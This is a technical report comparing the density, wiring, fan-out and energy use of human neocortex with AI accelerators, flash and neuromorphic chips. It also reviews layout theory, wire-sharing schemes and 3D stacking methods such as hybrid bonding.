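# Building chips as dense and interconnected as the human neocortex: the materials and manufacturing needed, and how long they may take

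## What is a neocortex-like chip, and how far are today's chips from one?

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it is about three millimetres thick, contains billions of nerve cells with thousands of connections each, and is responsible for most of what people call higher cognition. A computer chip is also a thin sheet, with billions of switches on its surface and layers of metal wire above them. Since the 1980s engineers have worked on neuromorphic systems, computers whose circuits imitate some features of nervous tissue, such as sparse electrical pulses and memory placed next to the circuits that use it.

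One position in the debate over when artificial intelligence will match people is that human-level AI may need hardware wired like the cortex, and that forecasters misjudge how long the materials and manufacturing for it will take. Either claim could be wrong on its own. The wiring may be irrelevant to intelligence, or it may matter but manufacturers could learn to make it quickly. Evaluating either claim requires defining "like the cortex" in numbers, because today's chips are already thousands of times denser than brain tissue on some measures and fall far short of it on others.

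In this report, neocortex-like hardware is hardware whose units connect in three dimensions, with a density and fan-out (the number of other units each unit signals directly) near the cortex's, and which stores the strength of each connection where that connection acts. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (Primavera and Shainline, 2021) proposes the strictest version, with a separate physical link between every pair of connected neurons. Existing digital machines instead use time-multiplexing, in which many logical connections take turns on one physical wire.

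### Inside the cortex

A neuron collects electrical signals through a tree of short branches called dendrites. If enough signals arrive close together, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse down its single output fibre, the axon, which branches many times. Where an axon touches another neuron, it can form a synapse, a contact through which the first neuron influences the second. The strength of a synapse changes with learning, so a synapse is both a connection and a memory cell.

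*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) gives one of the closest looks at this tissue in a human. It describes a small piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut it into 5,019 slices about 34 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), imaged each slice with an electron microscope, and used software to trace the cells and mark the synapses. In 1.05 cubic millimetres, the software detected about 150 million synapses and the team counted about 16,000 neurons, which is about 140 million synapses per cubic millimetre and roughly 9,300 per neuron. Most of the volume is wiring, with thin, uninsulated axons making up about 40% and dendrites another 26%, while cell bodies account for less than 10%.

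A density of one billion synapses per cubic millimetre fits mice better than people, but the human figure is less certain. When the team checked the software by hand, they found it had missed 11% of excitatory synapses (which push the receiving neuron towards firing) and 35% of inhibitory ones (which hold it back). Corrections for missed, false and mislabelled synapses nearly cancel, leaving a total of 153 million in the surgical sample. Yet *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, which used a different electron-microscope technique, reports an average of 0.41 billion per cubic millimetre in another part of the human temporal lobe, and cites 0.49 billion for one layer of Brodmann area 21. Area 21 lies on the same fold of the brain as the surgical sample, so location probably does not explain the threefold gap. Part of the gap may arise because the surgical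 sample includes cell bodies, blood vessels and a little white matter (the long-distance cabling under the cortex), where synapses are scarce. The best estimate for human cortex therefore seems to be a range of 0.14 to 0.49 billion synapses per cubic millimetre.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the MICrONS volume, a 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetre block of mouse visual cortex in which software found 524 million synapses, or 0.57 billion per cubic millimetre. Densities above a billion come from far smaller samples. *Tracing nerve fibers with volume electron microscopy to quantitatively analyze brain connectivity* (Turegano-Lopez, de las Pozas and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.08 billion per cubic millimetre in one layer of mouse cortex and 1.80 billion in another, but its blocks were about two million times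 smaller than the MICrONS volume and contained no cell bodies or blood vessels.

The length of axon is better established. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* and the Allen Institute's *scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* both give four kilometres for the MICrONS volume. An older estimate, repeated in *An Integrated Micro- and Macroarchitectural Analysis of the Drosophila Brain*, was 4,100 metres per cubic millimetre. Turegano-Lopez and colleagues measured 4.2 and 6.4 kilometres of excitatory axon in their two cortical layers, and 7.5 and 9.4 kilometres when they included every other fibre. The MICrONS axon length is also consistent with its synapse count. Four kilometres of axon with 524 million synapses has one synapse every 7.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and the longest excitatory axon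 that Bae and colleagues reconstructed, 18.9 millimetres with 2,483 output synapses, has the same spacing.

None of those lengths comes from human tissue, and mouse figures do not necessarily apply to humans. *Of mice and men* gives about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in human temporal cortex, against 137,600 in the mouse. The axon volume in the surgical fragment allows a rough check. If thin axons fill 40% of the tissue, four kilometres of them per cubic millimetre would have an average diameter of 0.36 micrometres, which is plausible for cortical axons. Four kilometres is therefore a reasonable round figure for humans too, perhaps within a factor of two either way.

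*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the whole human cortex at 12 to 16 billion neurons. Textbooks usually give its area as around 2,000 square centimetres, which is compatible with the range of roughly 1,600 to 3,300 implied by the neuron densities above and a thickness of three millimetres. With an area of 2,000 square centimetres, the cortex has a volume of about 600 cubic centimetres and between 90 and 290 trillion synapses. *A Case for 3D Integrated System Design for Neuromorphic Computing* (Kurshan, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the customary figure of 20 watts for a thinking person's brain, of which the cortex gets only part.

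### Inside a chip

Chips start as wafers, polished discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The human cortex, spread flat, would cover about three wafers. The basic part of a chip is the transistor, an electrically controlled switch. Manufacturers form billions of transistors in the wafer's surface, then cut the wafer into rectangular chips, or dies.

Chipmakers make the patterns on a chip by lithography. A machine projects the image of a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive film, a developer dissolves part of the film, and etching or deposition then transfers the pattern to the material underneath. The metal layers sit above the transistors. Each is a flat sheet of fine parallel wires embedded in insulator, and the wires in one layer usually run at right angles to those in the next. A vertical metal plug called a via joins a wire to the one above or below it. The pitch is the distance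 between the centres of neighbouring wires.

Every layer of a chip needs its own round of exposure, etching, filling and polishing. One exposure prints an enormous number of features, so adding features within a layer takes little extra work, but adding a layer means repeating the whole round. Brain tissue, by contrast, grows in all three directions at once.

Yield is the share of manufactured parts that work. In the simplest model, faults fall at random with a density *D* per unit of area, and a chip of area *A* has no faults with probability *e*^(−*AD*). Assuming 0.1 faults per square centimetre, a large chip of eight square centimetres has a 45% chance of being fault-free. For hardware with the cortex's area, the chance is *e*^(−200), or effectively zero. Chip designers already include spare circuits and switch off broken ones, but cortex-sized hardware would have to tolerate far more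 faults. The brain works even though its synapses often fail to pass on a signal; Primavera and Shainline put the reliability of a biological synapse at between 5% and 80% per signal.

The two kinds of chip that matter for this comparison are AI accelerators and 3D flash. An AI accelerator is a logic chip designed for the multiplications that dominate artificial neural networks, with fast memory chips mounted beside it. 3D flash, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, is the main exception to the rule that chips are flat. Its makers deposit hundreds of thin films, etch deep holes through the stack, and line the holes so that a memory cell forms at every level.

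### Four properties under one name

"As dense as the cortex" can refer to the number of parts in a given volume (synapses, transistors or stored bits), the length of wire in that volume, or fan-out, which depends on where the wires go rather than how many there are. People using any of these meanings are often also comparing energy per operation without saying so, since a brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb.

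A device can have one of these properties without the others. A flash chip packs its components extremely densely but has almost no fan-out, while a telephone exchange has enormous fan-out but very low density. Progress on one property is therefore little evidence of progress on the others, and extrapolating transistor counts forecasts only the first.

The table compares the cortex with an accelerator and a flash chip. The accelerator is roughly Nvidia's B200 of 2024, which has about 208 billion transistors on two dies and 192 gigabytes of attached memory, and draws around 1,000 watts. The values for its wiring and for the flash chip are round numbers assumed to be about right for leading-edge manufacturing, not measurements of a particular product. Most of the important gaps between the cortex and the chips would remain even if any of these values were off by a factor of two or three.

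| | Human cortex | AI accelerator | 3D flash | Basis of the cortical figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the working layer | about 3 mm | about 0.005 mm | about 0.015 mm | Shapson-Coe and colleagues |
| Area | about 2,000 cm² | about 16 cm² | about 0.5 cm² | textbook value |
| Parts per mm³ of working layer | 0.14 to 0.49 billion synapses | about 26 billion transistors | about 1,300 billion bits | Shapson-Coe and colleagues; *Volume electron microscopy* |
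| Parts under each mm² of surface | 0.4 to 1.5 billion synapses | about 0.13 billion transistors | about 20 billion bits | density times thickness |
| Wire per mm³ of working layer | about 4 km of axon (mouse) | about 30 km | not compared | NIH |
| Wire under each mm² of surface | about 12 km | about 0.15 km | not compared | mouse density times human thickness |
| Fan-out | thousands | a handful per logic gate | shared read-out lines | Bae and colleagues (mouse) |
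| Power | part of the brain's 20 W | about 1,000 W | below 1 W | Kurshan and colleagues |

### Wire

The length of wire per unit volume of a chip can be calculated from the pitch *p* of its metal layers, the number of layers *N* and their total thickness *t*. With *p* in millimetres, a strip of one layer one millimetre wide has room for 1/*p* wires side by side, so each square millimetre of the layer contains 1/*p* millimetres of wire. For *N* layers with the same pitch, the length per unit volume is *N*/(*p* × *t*).

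A simplified chip might have 15 layers of wiring, with an average pitch of 100 nanometres and a total thickness of five micrometres. (Real chips have much finer wires at the bottom and much coarser ones at the top.) If every track were filled, each layer would contain ten metres of wire per square millimetre, and all 15 would contain 150 metres. Dividing by the thickness gives 30 kilometres per cubic millimetre. Designers never fill every track, but even at half that density, the chip would have nearly four times as much wire per unit of volume as the mouse cortex has axon.

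If the four kilometres of axon in a cubic millimetre of cortex were straightened, they would form a grid of four million parallel fibres, each a millimetre long and half a micrometre from its neighbours. Chip factories can easily make wires this close together. If each metal layer takes up about twice its pitch in height, any layer with a pitch below roughly 350 nanometres fits more wire into a given volume than the cortex fits axon.

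However, nobody has built a stack of metal layers a millimetre thick. The stack in the example is five micrometres thick, and the cortex is 600 times thicker. If human cortex has the same density of axons as mouse cortex, it contains about 12 kilometres of axon under each square millimetre of surface, compared with 150 metres of wire on the same area of chip. Matching the cortex would take about 80 complete sets of metal layers stacked on top of one another, or about 160 if half of the tracks stay empty.

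Those sets would also have to connect vertically. When fibres run in random directions, the number crossing a flat cut per unit of area is half their length per unit of volume, so four kilometres per cubic millimetre means about two million axons cross every square millimetre of any plane. For stacked chips, Kurshan and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that about 200,000 vias per square millimetre, at a pitch of 2 to 2.5 micrometres, were feasible in high-volume manufacturing. That is a tenth of the axon density, which is also the benchmark for newer ways of joining layers.

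A chip's working layer holds more wire per cubic millimetre than mouse cortex, but the chip as a whole holds less. The result above is therefore compatible with an estimate, cited by Kurshan and colleagues, that biology packs its parts about 20 times more densely than silicon computing does. A full-thickness wafer is about 0.78 millimetres deep, and nearly all of that is plain silicon that supports the circuits. Including this silicon lowers the chip's wire density from 30 kilometres per cubic millimetre to about 0.2, a twentieth of the mouse figure. The match with the cited estimate is partly luck, since that estimate is about packaging and not wire, but biology is denser in both comparisons.

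### Storage

If a flash chip stores 20 billion bits per square millimetre in a stack of cells 15 micrometres high, it holds about 1.3 trillion bits per cubic millimetre of cells. That is between 2,700 and 9,000 times the number of synapses in the same volume of human cortex, and over 700 times the number in the same volume of the densest mouse sample. A synapse probably stores more than one bit, but it would have to store hundreds or thousands for cortex to match the storage density of flash.

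Even though flash chips are thin, they can store enough values to match the cortex. At one byte (eight bits) per synapse, the strengths of all the synapses in a human cortex would fit on between half a wafer and two wafers of flash, while the cortex itself would cover three wafers to a depth of three millimetres. Manufacturers can therefore already make small enough parts and store enough numbers for neocortex-like hardware. They still lack sufficient depth of wiring, fan-out, access to all the stored values at once, and a way to do this on very little energy.

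### Reaching many parts at once

Among the mouse neurons whose axons Bae and colleagues corrected by hand, inhibitory cells made an average of 2,754 output synapses, ranging from 99 to 14,019. The axons of excitatory cells are thinner and harder to follow, and many leave the block, so the counts for those cells are best read as minimums. A neuron can have fewer targets than output synapses, because its axon can touch the same cell more than once. In the human fragment, 96.5% of the connections between an axon and a target cell consisted of a single synapse, but one rare pair of cells had 53.

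A logic gate on an ordinary chip typically drives a handful of others. Kurshan and colleagues cite a fan-out gap of about 10,000 times between biological and neuromorphic systems, but the synapse-to-neuron ratios they list suggest a much smaller gap for chips designed with brains in mind. The ratio is 244 for TrueNorth, an IBM chip of 2014, and 1,000 for SpiNNaker, a British machine assembled from many small processor cores, against 10,000 for the human brain. The brain figure is second-hand, but it is close to the surgical fragment's 9,300. So the shortfall for purpose-built machines is more like 10 to 40 times, and they get even that far by sharing wires. Giving one output thousands of wires of its own is hard because, as Primavera and Shainline point out, every extra branch of an electrical wire adds resistance and capacitance, and the signal has to charge the whole wire.

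A related limit is how fast stored data can be read. A flash chip with a trillion bits might read 16 kilobytes from each of four sections in about 50 microseconds. At that rate, reading the whole chip once takes about a minute and a half. The cortex doesn't have to read through its synapses in turn, because each one acts when its own axon delivers a pulse, and millions can act in the same millisecond. The accelerator's memory is much faster than flash, delivering about eight terabytes a second, enough to read all 192 gigabytes some 40 times a second. But its capacity is limited, and at one byte per synapse, storing a human cortex would take between 450 and 1,500 such accelerators, which would together draw roughly 0.5 to 1.5 megawatts.

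### Energy

Energy is the hardest of the four to compare, mostly because there is no agreed definition of an operation. Kurshan and colleagues report 26 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic event for TrueNorth and about 15 for Loihi, an Intel chip of 2018. A crude estimate for the brain divides 20 watts by 90 to 290 trillion synapses. If each synapse receives one pulse a second, each event uses between 0.07 and 0.23 picojoules, and the two chips use 65 to 380 times as much. The pulse rate is an assumption, and at one pulse every ten seconds the gap would be a tenth as large. Kurshan and colleagues also cite much larger ratios, 10,000 for TrueNorth and 100,000 for computers in general, which are hard to reconcile with their figures per event unless the comparison includes much more than synapses.

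Most of the accelerator's energy disadvantage comes from moving data rather than from arithmetic. If all 1,000 watts went to fetching one-byte connection strengths from memory, each fetch would use about 125 picojoules. If the same 1,000 watts went to arithmetic, at the chip's peak of roughly 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, one multiplication with its addition would use about 0.4 picojoules, which is within a factor of about six of the brain's figure for a synaptic event. An accelerator can spread the energy of a fetch by using the same number for hundreds of users' requests at once, which no brain can do, so its disadvantage is largest when it runs a single mind and shrinks as it runs more. This comparison treats a synaptic event as equivalent to one multiplication. If a synapse does more than that, the chip needs several operations to imitate it, and the brain's advantage is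 larger.

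## Why is a flat chip a poor match for cortical wiring, and how do existing machines get round it?

A designer who cannot build upwards can use extra area to make up for lacking the cortex's three millimetres of depth. That works well enough when each unit connects only to a few near neighbours. The area needed becomes large when many connections have to pass across the network, or when each unit has thousands of them. Around 1980, computer scientists began to work out how much area such networks need.

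### Cutting a network in half

The bisection width of a network, *B*, is the smallest number of wires that must be cut to split it into halves with equal numbers of units. A chain of 1,000 units has a bisection width of one. If every unit is wired directly to every other, the bisection width is 250,000.

Thompson's (1980) doctoral thesis, *A Complexity Theory for VLSI*, uses the bound that a flat layout needs an area of at least *B*²/4, measured in squares one wire-width across. Roughly, this is because a straight cut across a square chip of area *A*, placed so that half of the units lie on each side, is √*A* long. Only about √*A* wires can cross the cut, and at least *B* must. Doubling *B* therefore doubles the chip's minimum side length and quadruples its minimum area. Making the chip long and thin doesn't avoid the limit, because a cut across its width has room for even fewer wires.

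Leighton and Rosenberg (1984), in *Three-Dimensional Circuit Layouts*, applied the same reasoning to a solid block. A cut across the longest dimension of a block of volume *V* has an area of at most *V*^(2/3), so the volume must be at least *B*^(3/2). (Strictly, their proof keeps cutting until every unit stands alone, and *B* is a measure of the wires cut over the whole sequence.) They also showed how to build layouts close to this minimum. For the hardest networks to lay out, *B* is proportional to the number of units *N*, so the area grows as *N*² and the volume as *N*^(3/2). With a million units, and ignoring constant factors, the flat version needs a thousand times as many grid cells as the solid one.

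A fixed number of layers doesn't deliver all of this saving, because the results for solid layouts depend on the height growing with the network, as *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) points out. With *H* layers, Leighton and Rosenberg found that the volume and the longest wire can shrink by a factor of *H* at best, which shrinks the footprint by *H*². They also found that for moderate heights, a designer can get nearly all of the benefit by keeping every unit on one layer and using the others only for wires. That would help chipmakers, because metal layers are much easier to add than layers of transistors. However, each wire in their model joins just two units, while an axon branches to thousands, and they left the general case of branching wires open.

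Some networks need long wires even when they are built in three dimensions. *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers* (Vitanyi, 1987) shows that in highly symmetric networks where any unit can reach any other in a few steps, the average wire must get longer as the network grows, even if wires have no thickness. A brain-sized network fits into a brain-sized space only if most of its connections are short.

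### How local is cortical wiring?

Suppose that the targets of the cortex's 14 billion or so neurons were scattered at random over the whole sheet. Nearly every axon would then cross any cut that divides the sheet in half, and *B* would be about 14 billion. The simplified chip of the previous section, with 15 metal layers at a pitch of 100 nanometres, has room for about 75,000 wires across each millimetre of a cut, since only half of its layers run in the right direction. To fit 14 billion wires, the chip would need sides of nearly 190 metres and an area of 3.5 hectares. A solid block with the axon density of mouse cortex could pass the same number of fibres through a square face with sides of 8.4 centimetres.

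Bounds for random networks greatly overstate the area a cortex-like chip would need. Each hemisphere has about half of the neurons, and textbooks usually put the corpus callosum, the main bundle between the two, at about 200 million fibres, a seventieth of the figure for a random network. Because area grows with the square of *B*, the flat chip shrinks nearly 5,000-fold, to seven square metres or about 100 wafers.

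Short connections also take up space. The axon lengths in the previous section imply 80 full sets of metal layers over the cortex's area, or 16 square metres in total, so local wiring needs more area than the callosum does. According to a theorem in *On the Energy Complexity of LDPC Decoder Circuits* (2015), a network on a plane with *N* units and *E* connections needs an area of at least 0.043 × *E*²/*N*, again in squares one wire-width across. If every unit has *F* connections, the minimum area per unit grows as *F*², however short those connections are. For a logic gate with a fan-out of four, this is less than one square. For a neuron with 9,300 separate connections, it is 3.7 million squares, or 0.037 square millimetres at 100 nanometres per wire. Branching wires and extra layers reduce that figure, but high fan-out still requires more area.

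### Rent's rule

Engineers describe the mix of short and long connections with Rent's rule, which dates from the 1960s. It relates the number of units in a block of a circuit, *N*, to the number of connections that cross the block's boundary, *C*. In most designs, *C* = *k* × *N*^*p*, where *k* is a constant and *p*, the Rent exponent, lies between 0 and 1. A low exponent means nearly all connections stay inside the block. No underlying theory predicts the rule. It is an observed pattern with some scatter, as *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* stresses.

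The exponent *p* matters because the edge of a flat block grows only as *N*^(1/2), and the surface of a solid block as *N*^(2/3). If *p* is larger than the boundary's exponent, the connections outgrow the boundary, and the designer has to spread the units out or add more wiring.

In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains*, Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) estimated the exponent for a benchmark chip circuit, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and two maps of human brain connections made from scans. They repeatedly split each network where this cut the fewest connections, and got 0.73 for the chip, 0.77 for the worm, and 0.75 and 0.78 for the human maps. The margins of error are between 0.04 and 0.07, so the four estimates are practically the same, and all exceed two-thirds.

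At an exponent of 0.75, a network that grows a thousandfold needs 32 times as much area per unit on a plane, but only 2.4 times as much volume per unit in three dimensions. For the hardest networks, the factors are 1,000 and 32. Flat hardware is still at a serious disadvantage at 0.75, but a much smaller one than in the worst case.

Bassett and colleagues also rewired the networks on a computer. Random connections were on average four times as long as the real ones in one human map, and 2.4 times as long in the other. Rewiring the second map to make its connections as short as possible roughly halved their length, but made the network much simpler. So brains seem to have some long connections that they could in principle do without.

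It is uncertain how far this carries over to individual neurons. The chip circuit had only 440 units, and the human maps had 104 and 1,000 regions, each containing millions of neurons. *The fractal brain* treats it as an open question whether Rent's rule holds in the mammalian neocortex at all.

### Testing "The Dimensionality Gap"

*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses the same geometry to argue that emulating a brain on conventional chips is impractical. It assumes 86 billion neurons with 7,000 connections each and derives barriers in communication, memory bandwidth and energy, but each derivation has a problem.

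For communication, the preprint compares the *N*^(2/3) wires that cross the middle of a solid network with the *N*^(1/2) that cross a flat one, and multiplies the ratio, *N*^(1/6), by the fan-out. But the abstract gives *N*^(2/3) times the fan-out, which is about 290,000 times larger. The text also gives the sixth root of 86 billion as 660, when it is about 66. Correcting the root lowers the excess traffic from 46 to 4.6 quadrillion data movements a second, which would need about 4,600 processors at the preprint's rate of a trillion movements a second each. Even this is probably too high, because a message can cross the middle once and be copied on the far side, so the ratio need not be multiplied by the full fan-out.

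The bandwidth calculation is correct. If each neuron fires once a second and each synaptic update moves eight bytes, the machine has to move 4.8 million gigabytes a second, which is the combined memory bandwidth of about 1,400 Nvidia H100s (AI accelerators released in 2022). The preprint adds that scattered memory accesses may achieve only 1 to 10% of peak bandwidth, which would raise the requirement to between 14,000 and 140,000 H100s. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 in 2024, and companies have built clusters of around 100,000. The preprint concedes that 10,000 to a million processors could be enough.

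The preprint estimates the H100's energy use per operation by dividing its 700 watts by 10 trillion operations a second, and gets roughly 60 picojoules. Nvidia specifies about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly a hundred times more. At that rate, the chip uses about 1.4 picojoules per step if a multiplication and its addition count as one step. This is seven times the preprint's figure for the brain, rather than 300 times.

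A large gap remains once memory access is included. At the 640 picojoules that the preprint allows for fetching a number from off-chip memory, 100 trillion fetches a second take 64 kilowatts, against the brain's 20 watts. The abstract's figure of six megawatts is about a hundred times larger, and the stated tenfold penalty for memory access doesn't account for it. A real cluster could well draw megawatts anyway. The preprint's 400 terabytes of connection strengths would fill 5,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which draw 3.5 megawatts at full power. The main reason would be the need to keep so many numbers in fast memory, which has little to do with the number of dimensions.

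### Many connections on one wire

The bounds on area assume that every connection has its own wire. *A Complexity Theory for VLSI* also covers connections that share wires by taking turns. If a computation has to send *I* bits across the middle of a chip, and *B* wires cross there, it takes at least *I*/*B* time steps. Combined with the bound on area, this means that area times the square of time is at least *I*²/4. A chip with a hundredth of the area may therefore need only ten times as long. Electronics can tolerate this delay because a wire on a chip can switch a billion times a second, while a cortical neuron fires perhaps a few times a second.

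Moradi and Manohar (2018), in *The Impact of On-chip Communication on Memory Technologies for Neuromorphic Systems*, rule out dedicated wires for cortical fan-out because chips run short of wiring even when a signal has only three or four destinations. Neuromorphic systems instead give each neuron a numerical address. When the neuron fires, its circuit puts the address on a shared link as a small packet. Routers pass the packet from link to link, and a memory table at the far end lists the synapses that should receive the pulse. This scheme is usually called address-event representation. *Spiking Neural Networks Hardware Implementations and Challenges* (Bouvier, Valentian and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard layout, in which a packet network connects many small cores that each store some of the connection strengths and update their own neurons.

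Suppose a link has 32 wires and carries one 32-bit address every nanosecond, or a billion a second. If neurons fire ten times a second, the link can serve 100 million of them. If the receiving end copies each address to 10,000 synapses, the 32 wires carry the traffic of a trillion connections.

That assumes the pulses are spread evenly over time. If 100 million neurons fired together, the last packet would arrive a tenth of a second late, and in many models of the brain the exact timing of a pulse carries information. To deliver every pulse within 0.1 milliseconds, even when all its neurons fire at once, a link can serve only 100,000 neurons, or a billion connections. The corpus callosum would then need 2,000 links, with 64,000 wires in total. At the wire density of the simplified chip, these would fit through a cut less than a millimetre long, compared with 2.7 metres for dedicated wires.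 Fast links need much thicker wires, but even at a hundredth of that density, the cut would be only nine centimetres long.

Computers shared wires among many links before most neuromorphic hardware existed. Vitanyi describes the Connection Machine of the 1980s, which had 65,536 small processors, 16 to a chip. Each processor had logical links to 12 others on different chips, and 24,576 physical wires carried the packets for all 393,216 links.

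### What sharing costs

Moradi and Manohar calculate a much higher bandwidth requirement for precise timing. In a network of a million neurons, average traffic between the two halves is five million pulses a second, but they calculate that 0.1-millisecond precision needs bandwidth for 50 billion. Their formula seems to overestimate the requirement, because it allows for a whole second's worth of pulses leaving at the same instant. If each neuron in one half fires once at that instant, five billion pulses a second is enough. Either way, the links have to be at least a thousand times faster than the average traffic requires, so they stand idle most of the time.

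Addresses also take up memory. For a million neurons with 10,000 connections each, a table that allows any wiring pattern needs about 33 bits per connection, four times as much as a one-byte connection strength. Moradi and Manohar put the total at 38.7 gigabytes. By the same calculation, the 90 to 290 trillion synapses of the human cortex would need 0.5 million to 1.7 million gigabytes. A dedicated wire needs no such table because its position determines where the signal goes. To save memory, designers restrict which neurons can connect to which, so their machines are less flexible than one might expect from their neuron counts.

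Communication seems to use a modest share of the energy in existing machines. Moradi and Manohar attribute to it about 10% of TrueNorth's power and 12% of the power used by a board of the first SpiNNaker machine. Leakage and other standby power account for 60% and 36% respectively. Both machines have low fan-out, and communication's share would probably be higher in one with cortical fan-out. Even a 10% share limits the gains from improving other components, because eliminating all other power use would make the system only ten times more efficient.

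### The largest machines

The biggest neuromorphic systems now have more than a billion neurons. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives 1.15 billion for Hala Point, which Intel built from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, and over two billion for Darwin Monkey, a Chinese system with 960 chips.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power | Wiring between cores or chips |
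|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (one chip) | 1 million | 256 million | 256 | about 0.07 W | flat mesh, shared links |
| SpiNNaker2 (one chip) | over 150,000 | set by software | varies | about 0.4 W | flat mesh with opposite edges joined |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | up to 128 billion | about 110 | up to 2,600 W | flat links between chips |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 W | shared packet network |

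Neuron counts have grown two-thousandfold since TrueNorth, but the number of synapses per neuron has fallen, while neurons in the human cortex have thousands each. Matching the cortex's synapses would take between 900 and 2,900 Darwin Monkey computers, drawing roughly 2 to 6 megawatts. That is more than the 0.5 to 1.5 megawatts given for ordinary accelerators in the previous section, but those accelerators stored only connection strengths. Storing a full table of addresses as well would take about seven times as many accelerators.

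On SpiNNaker2, the successor to SpiNNaker, the more densely neurons connect, the fewer each chip can simulate. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports 152 small processors per chip and over 1.8 billion synaptic events a second, with the network advancing in one-millisecond steps. According to *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026), each processor can simulate between 250 and 1,000 neurons, depending on how densely they connect. A chip can therefore simulate about 150,000 neurons in a sparse network, but that could drop by a factor of four in a denser one. Each board links 48 chips and so holds at most about seven million neurons.

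Wafer-scale chips take the outward strategy to its limit. The manufacturer keeps the wafer whole instead of cutting it into dies, so signals between neighbouring circuits never have to leave the silicon, and spare cores and links replace faulty ones. The European BrainScaleS project used whole wafers for neuromorphic hardware over a decade ago, and *DarwinWafer* (2025) presents a newer wafer-scale neuromorphic chip. The best-known commercial example is the WSE-3, made by the American company Cerebras, which has 900,000 cores in a flat mesh and 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer. Storing the synapses of a human cortex at one byte each would take 2,000 to 6,600 of these wafers. The WSE-3 has nearly 60 times the area of a large ordinary chip, but a line across its middle is less than eight times as long, so fewer wires per core can cross that line.

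## Can enough layers of circuitry be stacked?

Circuits stacked face to face can connect across their whole area, whereas the wires between two halves of a flat chip, even a wafer-scale one, must all cross the line that divides them. About 750,000 wires fit across the middle of a square centimetre of the simplified chip described earlier. *台积电将于 IEDM 2026 首次公开 A14 工艺细节* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news item, gives a vertical contact pitch of 4.5 micrometres for A14, a process that the chipmaker TSMC plans to put into production in 2028. At that pitch, the same square centimetre has nearly five million connections to the chip above it.

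Hardware with a separate wire for every axon would need much more than that. About two million axons cross each square millimetre of any plane through mouse cortex, so every joint between neighbouring tiers (layers of active devices, each with its own wiring) would need about the same density of contacts. To hold as much wire as the cortex has axon, the stack would also need the 80 to 160 full sets of metal layers calculated earlier. Laboratories have already exceeded that density of contacts, but nobody is close to stacking that many tiers of logic circuits.

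### Solder and holes through the silicon

The oldest way of stacking joins finished chips with solder. The factory etches deep holes into the silicon, lines them with insulator, fills them with copper, and grinds away the back of the wafer until the copper shows. These copper posts are called through-silicon vias. The factory then puts small dots of solder, called micro-bumps, on one face, places the next chip on top, and melts the solder to join the two. Most of the stacked memory beside today's AI accelerators is made this way.

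According to an older article in Semiconductor Engineering, IBM's soldered chip stacks have a pitch of 50 micrometres, and neuromorphic chips with many connections will need a pitch of 10. Commercial micro-bumps today probably fall between the two. A 50-micrometre pitch allows 400 contacts per square millimetre, and a 10-micrometre pitch allows 10,000, which is still only 1/200 of the number of axons.

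Much finer solder joints are difficult to make because molten solder spreads sideways and can connect neighbouring bumps. The vias also take up space. Copper fills a hole reliably only if the hole's depth is no more than about ten times its width, so a via through 50 micrometres of silicon is about five micrometres across. Copper expands more than silicon when it warms, which strains the silicon around each via, so designers keep transistors out of that area.

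Thinner silicon allows narrower vias. *3D integration*, from the Belgian research centre imec, describes how a factory can bond two wafers and then thin one enough to shrink the connections through it to around 100 nanometres. This only helps if the joint between the wafers is equally fine, and solder joints can't be made that fine.

### Bonding copper to copper

Hybrid bonding joins two finished surfaces without solder. Each surface is an insulator with small copper pads set into it. The factory polishes both surfaces until the insulator is extremely flat and the copper lies a few nanometres below it, then aligns them and presses them together. The insulators stick on contact. Moderate heating then expands the copper until the facing pads meet and fuse.

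In May 2026, imec (2026) and EV Group, an Austrian maker of bonding machines, reported joining whole 300-millimetre wafers this way at a pitch of 200 nanometres. Each wafer carried four layers of wiring. The error in lining up the pads, called the overlay, was below 40 nanometres on every die. Part of the improvement came from measuring how wafers distort during bonding, then printing the pads slightly out of place to compensate.

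*Imec and EVG push hybrid bonding to 200 nanometers* (van Gerven, 2026) says that, as a rule, the overlay error must be within a quarter of the pitch. At a 200-nanometre pitch the limit is 50 nanometres, and the new result is slightly below that. A year earlier, imec had reached 25 nanometres at a 300-nanometre pitch, but only on 95% of dies. The new result is less precise but holds on every die, which matters more than precision for a tall stack because each added wafer brings another chance of a misaligned spot.

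A pitch of 200 nanometres gives 25 million contacts per square millimetre on a square grid, and about 29 million on the hexagonal grid used in imec's test. Both figures are more than ten times the estimated density of axons, which is two million per square millimetre. A pitch of about 700 nanometres would be enough to match that estimate, and 500 nanometres would be enough even if the density in human cortex is twice the estimate.

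These were only two test wafers, with wiring patterns for electrical measurements. A tier in the middle of a stack needs pads on both faces and connections through its silicon at the same pitch. After each bond, the factory would have to thin the upper wafer to about a micrometre, make vias through the remaining silicon, and build a new set of pads on its back. Each of these steps exists, but repeating them all a hundred times on one stack without warping it would be harder.

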